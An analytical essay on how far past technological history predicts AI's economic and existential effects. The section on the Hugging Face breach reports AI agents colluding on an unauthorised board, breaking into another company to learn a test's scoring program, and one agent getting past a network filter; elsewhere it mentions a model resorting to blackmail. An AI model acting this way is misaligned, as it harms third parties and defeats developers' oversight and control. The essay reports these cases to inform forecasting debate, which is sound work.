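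Both sides can be right about the numbers, since many people may use a tool while few rely on it for much of their work. The number who rely on it matters more for adjustment. An office worker who asks a chatbot to reword an email isn't about to lose her occupation. Still, moving from light to heavy use is easier than starting, because she already has the tool and knows roughly what it does. The share of working hours spent using AI will also become a worse measure as AI improves, because an AI agent (a system that carries out a long task by itself) could do a week of bookkeeping overnight without any employee spending hours using AI.

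*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI makes existing work cheaper and also makes new products worth developing. When the improvement arrives all at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6 per cent. When the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years, because there is time for firms to expand and for new products to reach the market. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and the figures depend on their modelling assumptions. But the comparison supports the claim that past transitions succeeded partly because they were slow.

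### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

AI might speed up its own adoption. When factories went electric, engineers had to work out new layouts and managers had to learn them. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of that work by studying how a firm operates, writing the software that connects its old systems and training the staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree. If AI can do this, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt it, because electricity could not help factories reorganize.

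Some people point out that AI has done little for productivity so far. The review also reports the reply that electricity had done little for productivity after twenty years too. One would expect a long period with little effect whether or not a transformation was coming, so such a period barely helps to predict one.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Improving an AI system's design does not change the rules for air traffic control or how governments buy equipment.

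But old organisations don't always have to change, because new ones can replace them. Esposito and Zhang use American census data to measure how much this happened as computers spread. Between 1982 and 1998, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms that had appeared since 1978 accounted for 42 per cent of private payroll employment. New firms add jobs in any period, so this growth isn't evidence that computers were responsible. But twenty years was long enough for firms with no old habits to reach that share, and an AI firm that needs few employees or buildings could grow faster.

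Narayanan and Kapoor's critics worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Thompson notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. He also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60 per cent chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would produce superintelligence, since the outside obstacles would remain. In a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

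Other critics accept that diffusion may be slow but deny that this makes AI normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still not resemble those of earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself predicts AI will eventually automate large parts of most occupations, which the internet did not do. The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the case for slow diffusion. People can adjust to very large changes if they have enough time and other work to move into, as the decline of farm work showed.

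Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes like this one depend much more on beliefs about how technology has changed society in the past than on technical facts about AI. This helps explain why expertise in AI hasn't settled the matter, since someone can know exactly how a language model works without knowing how long a hospital takes to change its procedures.

### Engels' pause

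Slow diffusion gives people time to adapt, but not a share of the gains. Most people got their share through wages, which were slow to rise in Britain, the first industrial economy.

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by about 46 per cent, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by about 12 per cent. Real wages grew by less than 0.2 per cent a year, which a worker would hardly have noticed. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by about 123 per cent compared with about 90 per cent.

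Wages and output rose together over the whole period from 1780 to 1900, but someone who was 20 in 1780 could have worked for a lifetime and seen almost no rise in wages. Historians disagree about how far wages lagged behind output because the answer depends on which prices they use to adjust wages. Gregory Clark's estimates make the early decades look better than Allen's do.

They also disagree about what ended the pause. In Allen's account, new machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Factory owners reinvested the profits, and once each worker had enough capital to use, wages began to catch up. On this explanation, the pause would have ended by itself.

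In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticise the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the assumption that workers gain whenever productivity rises. They argue that workers gain only if a technology makes employers want more of them and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the value they add. Early textile machines mostly replaced skilled workers, and Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824. Railways and later industries created many new kinds of job, and workers gradually won legal unions and the vote.

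British wages were already rising in the 1850s, but Parliament gave the vote to large numbers of working men only in 1867 and full legal status to unions only in 1871. So new kinds of work, or the growing stock of capital that Allen describes, must have started the recovery. Political power may have made it larger and more secure.

Acemoglu and Johnson's clearest evidence that bargaining power matters comes from the American South. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibre from seed, greatly increased the demand for labour on cotton plantations. But the labourers were enslaved, so their owners took the gains, and the labourers themselves were worse off. The boom also helped slavery spread westwards.

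Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year were arriving in the United States. The First World War cut this off, and Congress then passed laws to restrict immigration. Workers became hard to replace just as factory electrification was reaching its height. By David and Wright's figures, industrial workers' hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. David and Wright say this rise was largely independent of electric power, so a forecaster who credits it all to electrification will expect too much from the next technology.

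### Leontief's horses

All these accounts assume that employers still need people. In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, questioned that assumption. He predicted that the role of humans in production would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming did when tractors arrived.

Horses are a good test of trend extrapolation. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased demand for them, because railways needed horses to carry goods to and from stations. A forecaster in 1900, looking back on a hundred years of steam power, could have concluded that more machines would mean more work for horses. But the internal combustion engine could make the short trips that railways had left to horses, and the number of working horses in Britain fell from about 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924, according to Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*. Clark adds that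 there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but that wage no longer covered its feed.

Unlike horses, people can learn a new trade, own shares in the company that makes the tractors, and vote for a government that taxes it. But retraining helps only if there is a trade that machines can't do more cheaply, and most people own too little to live on the returns. That leaves the vote, and the most developed version of Leontief's worry is about what would happen to it.

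### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people.

In this argument, a company that replaces employees with cheaper AI systems undercuts one that doesn't, so managers replace them even if they would rather not. Wages then make up less of the economy, and companies have less reason to cater to people who live on them. Governments lose income tax from workers and come to rely on taxes from the firms that own the AI systems. They also need fewer human soldiers, police officers and clerks, so fewer people could refuse to carry out an unjust order. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, so ideas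 can spread without serving anybody's interests.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters might stop companies from replacing workers, but this would be harder if the companies paid for the government and AI systems supplied most of the political argument. At every step, someone has a sensible reason to go along. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be permanent and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

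If "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) is right, past improvement has a weaker foundation than most people suppose. The usual explanation credits democracy, public health and mass education. The paper can accept this and add that governments paid for schools partly because they wanted capable workers and soldiers. The institutions that spread the gains would then depend, as wages do, on demand for human labour.

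The evidence for this is mixed. Governments that live on oil money have less need to tax their citizens, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea in 1969 and still is, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Retired people are another counterexample, since few of them work, yet rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care. But retired people can vote, and most younger voters have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had to maintain its institutions when hardly anyone's work was needed.

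### The economists' reply

Many economists reply that demand for human work will not disappear, because technology creates tasks as well as destroying them. Esposito and Zhang report an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018, and 74 per cent of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A forecaster in 1940 who had listed every job that machines might take over would have missed most of the jobs people moved into.

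This is strong evidence against assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. It doesn't show whether new work is appearing faster or slower than before, and two sets of estimates point in opposite directions. In Autor's data, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 per cent of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 per cent in 2000. Another economist, Jeffrey Lin, used different lists of titles and found that the share fell from 8.2 per cent in 1990 to 4.4 per cent in 2000.

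The new tasks may also arrive late. In American industries that seemed most exposed to automation, judging by patents, employment at established firms had already fallen behind by 1982, and newer firms had made up hardly any of the shortfall. Esposito and Zhang's estimates suggest that newer firms had made up well over half of the shortfall by 1998, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no recovery.

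Popper's question about what condition a trend depends on also applies here. New tasks went to people because machines were built for particular purposes, and none yet existed for a task that had just appeared. When firms first needed web designers, they had to hire people. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would remove this condition, and the number of new job titles since 1940 would then no longer help predict the number of new jobs for people.

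The other part of the reply is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Even someone who is worse at everything can have paid work, as long as the better party's time is limited. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still keeps the secretary, because typing would take up hours she could bill to clients. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith applies this to machines, arguing that computing power is limited, so it will go to the work where it adds most, and people can do the rest.

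The argument is valid, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Suppose an AI system can plan ten school lessons in an hour and a teacher can plan one. If an hour of computing costs £100, a school will pay the teacher up to £10 for a lesson, since that is what it would pay to have the AI plan one. If the price of computing falls to £5 an hour, the most she can earn is 50p a lesson. She would still have a comparative advantage in planning lessons, as Clark's horses still had one in pulling carts.

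Cheap computing would also make many of the things she buys cheaper. In a world where machines make nearly everything, 50p might buy a lot, though it would go less far on rent or food, which require land. Her living standard would then depend on whether computing stays scarce and what happens to the price of necessities, and comparative advantage doesn't determine either.

Current employment figures don't show which side is right. In May 2026 Thompson wrote that American unemployment was still under 5 per cent and economic growth was about average. Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs gained and lost up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. They point out that their model gives this result for AI that spreads gradually, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on employment. Some studies of business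 registrations and applications find 10 to 20 per cent more new businesses in industries where AI can help founders start up. Many new businesses never hire anyone, so it is too early to count these as jobs.

### Signs that the causes are holding or failing

The best evidence that diffusion is still slow would be a long delay between AI systems doing a task in tests and firms using them for it without close supervision. The history of electrification will have been a good guide if hospitals in 2030 are still working out how to use the systems of 2026, but not if each new generation of systems goes into routine use sooner than the last. Productivity statistics will be slow to show this, but a rise across nearly every industry at once, as in the 1920s, would mean that firms had moved beyond fitting AI into their old ways of working. Another sign that the historical pattern no longer holds would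 be new firms built around AI taking business from established ones much faster than new firms did in the twenty years after 1978.

Wages are a better guide to the demand for labour than the number of jobs, because people can stay employed while their pay falls behind. If wages keep up with output per worker, the gains are still reaching workers. If wages lagged for a few years, that could be a short version of Engels' pause. It would be more worrying if AI systems were also taking over new kinds of work soon after that work appeared, since new jobs like those that ended the last pause might then never go to people.

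Job losses alone could mislead in the other direction, because payroll statistics record a closed department quickly and a new industry slowly. Esposito and Zhang calculate that statistics that pick up new work late can exaggerate displacement for years. Forecasters can get an earlier reading from the number of new firms that go on to hire people.

Kulveit and his co-authors' claim about institutions is harder to test, but part of it would show up in public accounts. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a reason to care whether its citizens are employed. That reason weakens as more of the money comes from a few AI companies instead. Strikes would be a more direct test. Dockers and train drivers have often won better pay because ports and railways stopped until they went back to work. If employers could keep them running through a long strike, workers would have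 lost one of the main ways they claimed a share of past improvement.

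## The case that the record does not extend to technologies that differ in kind

People who hold the causes view can keep using the historical record wherever they find causes that still operate. On the limits view, a technology can differ so much from earlier ones that we could infer little about it even from a complete account of past causes. This view draws on the old question of what, if anything, people can learn from experience.

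### Hume's question

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked why people who have eaten bread before expect the next loaf to nourish them. Logic doesn't require this expectation, because a loaf could look the same and be poisonous without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that the future has always resembled the past assumes that it will continue to do so, which is the point in question.

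Hume thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. His description of how people learn from it is more useful to a forecaster. People expect similar effects from causes that appear similar, and appearances can mislead. Eggs look alike, but nobody expects them all to taste the same. When something is entirely new, looking at it closely doesn't reveal what effects it will have. Adam could not have worked out from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would drown him.

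Hume's Adam, with no experience of water, could not have worked out that it would drown him or that it would quench his thirst. If a technology were entirely new, the same reasoning would support the claim that nobody knows how it will turn out, but not the claim that it will end in disaster. Few technologies are that new. AI systems run on ordinary computers, companies sell them, and engineers have years of experience with the weaker ones, so the argument is about how much of that experience applies to more capable ones.

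### The chicken and the turkey

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell concludes that the chicken needed "more refined views" about when to expect nature to repeat itself. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Nassim Taleb (2008) replaces the chicken with a turkey that eats well for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the turkey's statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, so it is most confident of this on the evening before it dies.

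These stories are useful to a forecaster because there was a particular reason to expect the meals to stop. The mere possibility that a regularity will stop is no help, since it applies even to the sunrise. In a television interview reprinted in My Money Blog's *Taleb's Thanksgiving Turkey*, Taleb says that a butcher feeds the turkey. A butcher feeds a turkey in order to sell it, and kills it for the same reason. The turkey takes each meal as evidence of goodwill, but each meal brings it closer to the weight at which the butcher will kill it.

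A dog on the same farm may also have had 1,000 meals from the same man, and it will get another tomorrow. The two records are identical, so no one could tell the animals apart by analyzing the meals statistically. That requires knowing why the man feeds each of them. Russell gives his own example of a refined view later in the chapter, *On Induction*. The rule that unsupported bodies fall has exceptions, such as balloons, but the law of gravitation and the laws of motion explain both why a stone falls and why a balloon rises. In the same way, the rule that farmers fatten poultry for sale explains both the meals and the killing.

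Taleb was mainly criticising banks. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime mortgage loans, reasoning that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe. During the boom, easy lending pushed up house prices, which let struggling borrowers sell or refinance, so few defaulted. The low default rate encouraged more lending, and this lending led to the losses of 2007 and 2008.

To use the turkey example against the default view, a critic therefore has to find something that produced the past benefits and could also end them. For AI, the obvious candidate is capability. A system that plans better and needs less supervision is more useful to customers, but it could also do more damage if it pursued the wrong goal. Good behaviour might also depend on the system being weak, because a system that cannot escape correction has a reason to behave well whatever its goals.

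These are reasons to ask whether AI is more like the turkey or the dog, but they don't settle the question. Jet engines have become both more powerful and safer.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom agrees that the balls drawn so far have been overwhelmingly good for humanity, but he credits the absence of a black ball to luck, not careful policy.

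The main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Any capable student could have destroyed a city, and governments would have had to confiscate glass or watch everyone all the time. Bombs are hard to build because of physics rather than human caution.

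The limits view is at its most persuasive in the case of nuclear weapons. Szilard could have studied every earlier invention without learning whether a nuclear bomb would be easy or hard to make, because that depended on the physical properties of uranium.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population,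 or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A long run of safe inventions cannot show that a catastrophic one is impossible. It does make it less likely that catastrophic inventions are common, at least among inventions like those people have already made. Later inventions may differ in kind, since more of them could put great destructive power in the hands of a few people.

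The urn metaphor is imperfect because inventors choose what to look for, whereas someone drawing from an urn picks blindly. Some inventions also protect people from other inventions, as vaccines protect them from engineered diseases. Bostrom acknowledges that the metaphor has important limitations and that inventing a defence can close a vulnerability.

He also counts an invention as a black ball only if it destroys the civilization that made it. This excludes European ships and weapons, although he says that the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia could regard them as a black ball. Anyone who lists ocean-going ships among the inventions that turned out well is ignoring the harm to these peoples.

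Much of the criticism of Bostrom concerns his claim that full protection against some "black balls" (inventions that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) would require real-time surveillance of everyone. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that such inventions are possible but argues that this surveillance would not help. A reader can reject the surveillance and still accept Bostrom's claim that such inventions may be possible.

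### Is "technology" too broad a category?

The urn metaphor puts all inventions in one category. In *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to that category. She points out that a plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technology. They have little in common beyond giving people some new ability, so she argues that "all technology" is not a valid reference class for forecasting what the next technology will do.

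She thinks past technological progress was worth the harm it caused. But she says that people who list technology's successes tend to forget nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, which are technologies too. In her view, calling AI a weapon, or eventually an alien mind, would be as accurate as calling it a technology.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, agreed with most of this in the comments under her post. He still defended "technological progress is good" as a default that evidence can override, like "lying is bad". Elmore asked why he didn't already treat AI as an exception. He replied that he had seen no good argument for expecting catastrophe under ordinary business incentives.

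Julian Hazell then suggested that someone could think AI has a 90 per cent chance of turning out wonderfully and still find the other 10 per cent unacceptable, especially since reversing course would be so hard. Barnett agreed that the risk was "way too high" and said he favoured careful regulation. He maintained only that AI might well turn out to be the best technology ever.

By this point the two men hardly disagreed about policy. A base rate of good outcomes helps someone judge whether AI will probably be beneficial, but not how much risk to accept. Taleb makes a similar point about drinking water. A thirsty person can refuse water without evidence that it is poisonous, because she needs evidence that it is safe before she drinks it. Chilson demands the opposite, that those who warn of disaster provide extraordinary evidence. If regulators applied Taleb's rule to every new product, nobody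 could sell one, so the rule makes sense only where a mistake would be ruinous, and somebody still has to show that this is true of AI.

Another commenter defended the broad category on statistical grounds, arguing that more cases give a more reliable estimate and that nobody can justify a narrower class because nobody yet has a human-level AI to examine. More cases do reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias that comes from pooling cases with different risks. An insurer that pools motorcycles with buses will charge both groups the wrong premium, however much data it has.

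### Learning from accidents

Many dangerous technologies became safer because people studied their failures. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators at Farnborough in England put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal cracked. Metal fatigue had caused the crashes, and engineers changed how they designed and tested cabins.

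Learning from aircraft accidents works only if people are left afterward to find the cause and change later aircraft. A failure that ended civilization would leave nobody to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this point. In a passage that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes at length, they distinguish two periods. In the first, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when engineers change its goals, while in the second it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, "on the first try".

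Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They think AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They say Microsoft is already in that position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity. Engineers can find and correct problems during that stage, as they did with cars, planes and electricity. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its language models far more controllable by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it, without discovering any general solution.

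This is a good answer to anyone who expects a sudden change, but a slow change could still be dangerous if lessons from weak systems stopped applying to strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

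Fatigue tests on the Comet airliner did not predict how long the aircraft would last in service. Before the crashes, a cabin section tested by the manufacturer lasted about 16,000 simulated flights, but the two lost aircraft each broke up after fewer than 1,300 real ones. Engineers had earlier overloaded the same section to check its strength, which accidentally toughened the metal around its windows. Nobody noticed this difference between the section and the aircraft until after the crashes.

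Where even one failure would be too many, people have to rely on theory, which can be good evidence of safety but which even very able people can get wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom quotes a report, dated 1946, which concluded that this was unreasonable to expect but that the lack of a good experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". That conclusion was right. In 1954, however, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

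### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

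METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation the same month. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a new model,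 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

Someone who trusts trial and error can see the same pattern here as in aviation. The failure was survivable, outside investigators published their findings, and OpenAI delayed valuable work while it improved its safeguards. Someone who holds the limits view will notice that hundreds of agents cooperated in a way their developer had tried to prevent, and that the developer took a week after the attack to recognise them as its own. A week might have been too long if more capable agents had been pursuing something worse than information about a scoring program.

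The breach is strong evidence against the view that developers could already contain their own agents, but it doesn't clearly favour either side on the question of extinction. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) as one of the most plausible future risks. According to METR, the attack was at least closely related to reward hacking. Barnett and colleagues had also written that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and nobody has accused these agents of that.

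The September escape is harder to interpret because it came after a round of repairs, which is a bad sign, but was also much smaller. A longer series of incidents would be more informative. If developers are learning as aircraft engineers did, serious escapes should become rarer even as agents become more capable.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The main objection to the limits view is that its supporters can protect it from any evidence. They can say that earlier technologies weren't intelligent, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way around obstacles such as the time it takes to run experiments, and that today's AI systems, which mostly behave well, may be too weak to count. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but if someone gives all of them, perhaps nothing short of the catastrophe could change her mind.

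Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes predictions about superintelligent machines but none that anyone could check on earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because its developers trained it to sound friendly, yet they count misbehavior as evidence of "alien drives". Their examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler".

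Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human failings. They compare suspecting hidden motives to worrying that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

Estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone have a similar problem, because nobody can check them against records of past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts them with an estimate by the London merchant John Graunt, who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone who doubted his figure could redo the calculation from the same records. Pinker made the same objection to Alexander's figures.

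On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied to Barnett and colleagues' essay that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. If so, we should expect not to see them in today's systems, and logical argument is a legitimate way to study them. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. This is a good reply to the point about blackmail, since a familiar motive doesn't make blackmail less harmful to its victims.

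Optimists' prediction that good behaviour will last as AI systems become much more powerful is also untested. But this doesn't make the two sides even. A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, as the turkey's case shows, but it cannot justify great confidence, such as that expressed in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Naming the difference in advance

One way to answer the charge is to count a difference only if somebody named it before the outcome was known and explained how it would lead to a particular result. "AI will be much smarter than us" fails this test because no particular result follows from it. Bostrom's "black balls", technologies that would by default destroy the civilization that invents them, meet it because he specifies what would make a weapon ruinous, including how easily a small group could make it. Evidence that a weapon needs kilograms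 of plutonium, which is hard to obtain, therefore counts against the danger.

Some claims that pass this test are false alarms. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, critics warned that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Their claim passed because it named a difference and linked it to an outcome. It was also specific enough for physicists to answer, by pointing out that cosmic rays have hit the earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. A claim that passes the test therefore deserves a proper examination, but it may still turn out to be wrong.

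The rule also excludes some real dangers. When chlorofluorocarbons were new, nobody warned that they could damage the ozone layer, and chemists worked out the danger only in the 1970s. A regulator who took the lack of a named difference as proof of safety would have approved them. The rule is useful for judging existing arguments, but it gives no protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

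The mathematician Norbert Wiener met the requirement for AI in 1960. He warned that people who build a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener named two differences, independent action and a lack of time to intervene, and linked them to a specific result, a machine that pursues the wrong purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about the program that scored them fit the wrong purpose fairly well, but OpenAI was still able to intervene.

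This gives some support to the first part of the case for treating AI as different, but much less to the claim that everyone will die. Russell's discussion of swans is a good guide to how a forecaster should respond. Someone who has seen only white swans has good reason to expect the next one to be white. If she then learns that colour varies widely within many species, she should become less confident, but she should not conclude that the next swan will be black.

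To go further, those who expect disaster would have to predict what will happen at each stage before it. They could predict, for example, that methods for controlling one generation of AI systems will regularly fail on the next. If developers found that the same methods kept working on much stronger systems, the argument that there will be only one try would be much weaker.

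## What the record of living conditions shows

People who hold the default, causes and limits views all accept that living conditions have improved greatly over the last two centuries. A forecaster needs to know more, because a trend is a better guide to the future if it is long and well measured and has rarely reversed.

### The main measures

The table compares estimates for the early nineteenth century with recent ones. The child mortality figures come from *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026), and the latest extreme poverty figure comes from the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The other figures come from economic historians and UN agencies.

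| Measure | Early 19th century | Latest | Evidence for the early figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | More than 2 in 5 (1800) | 1 in 27 (2024) | Birth and death registers, mostly European |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 29 years (1800) | About 73 years (2023) | The same registers, plus estimates for places without them |
| Income per person, in 2011 dollars | About $1,100 (1820) | About $15,200 (2018) | Records of wages, harvests, taxes and prices |
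| Adults who can read and write | About 1 in 8 (1820) | About 7 in 8 (2020s) | Signatures on marriage registers, early censuses |
| People in extreme poverty | About 3 in 4 (1820, disputed) | 1 in 10 (2026) | Estimated incomes and the price of basic goods |

Life expectancy in a given year is the average age that newborns would reach if that year's death rates continued throughout their lives. If half of all children die at about two and the rest live to 56, life expectancy is 29, even though people aren't old at 29. Much of the rise since 1800 came from fewer children dying.

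Income per person has grown about fourteenfold since 1820, but the starting figure is rough because economic historians have few records from that time for most of the world. Income figures also leave out gains that nobody could have bought at the time. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 from an infected abscess that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today.

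To measure literacy, historians count how many brides and grooms signed the marriage register and how many only drew a cross. This is a crude test, since some people could write only their names, and others could read but not write.

Famine deaths are harder still to count, because someone has to estimate how many people would have died anyway. The famine researcher Alex de Waal has listed famines that killed at least 100,000 people. These famines killed nearly a million people a year on average between 1870 and 1980, and fewer than 100,000 a year in the decades after, although the world's population was much larger. But RTVE's *Muertes, desnutrición y falta de medicamentos* (2026) reports that famine struck parts of Sudan and Gaza in 2025.

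### Child deaths before modern records

Sweden set up the first national office for population statistics in 1749. For earlier periods, and for most other countries until much later, researchers have to work from parish registers, graves and studies of living hunter-gatherers.

*Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) compiles 43 estimates for historical societies and 20 for hunter-gatherers. On average, about 27 per cent of children died in their first year and 47.5 per cent died before puberty. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), which relies mainly on Volk and Atkinson's work, reports similar rates in places that had no contact with each other. About half of children died in childhood in ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca and eighteenth-century Bavaria.

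Each kind of evidence has its own faults. Archaeologists can tell a child's skeleton from an adult's, but they often can't tell the child's exact age. Small bones decay faster than large ones, and many societies buried infants with little or no ceremony. Priests often left dead newborns out of their registers. These faults all make child mortality look lower than it was, so the true figure may have been more than half.

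The hunter-gatherer figures are weaker evidence. All but one of the groups are modern, and many such groups live on poor land nobody else wanted or trade with their neighbours. The one prehistoric group, at Indian Knoll in what is now Kentucky, lost an estimated 56 per cent of its children before puberty.

Slow population growth gives good reason to believe that child mortality was very high, even without the evidence from skeletons. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the world's population grew by only about 0.04 per cent a year. If women had five children on average, only about two of the five can have lived to have children of their own.

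The world figure for 1800 is less certain than these local ones. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* (2026) uses UN estimates where they exist (from 1932 at the earliest) and figures from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, for earlier years. Few countries kept usable registers in 1800, so the world figure depends on assumptions about all the others. An error of several percentage points would make little difference to the overall decline, since the rate is now below 4 per cent.

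### Counting the extremely poor

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted so that $3 buys about as much in Ethiopia as in the United States. About 811 million people were below this line in 2026. The World Bank's overview page *Poverty* puts the 1990 figure at about 2.3 billion. China accounts for a large part of the fall, but the share of people in extreme poverty outside China also fell, from 33 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2025 (Our World in Data, 2026).

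When the World Bank (2025) raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, its estimate of the number of people below it in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that nobody had become poorer. The Bank bases its line on the national poverty lines of low-income countries, and several of those countries had raised theirs after improving their household surveys. The same update showed that the poorest tenth of the world could buy about 16 per cent more than the Bank had thought. The Bank's new estimate for 2024 was 817 million people, but it would have been about 540 million if the line had risen only with inflation.

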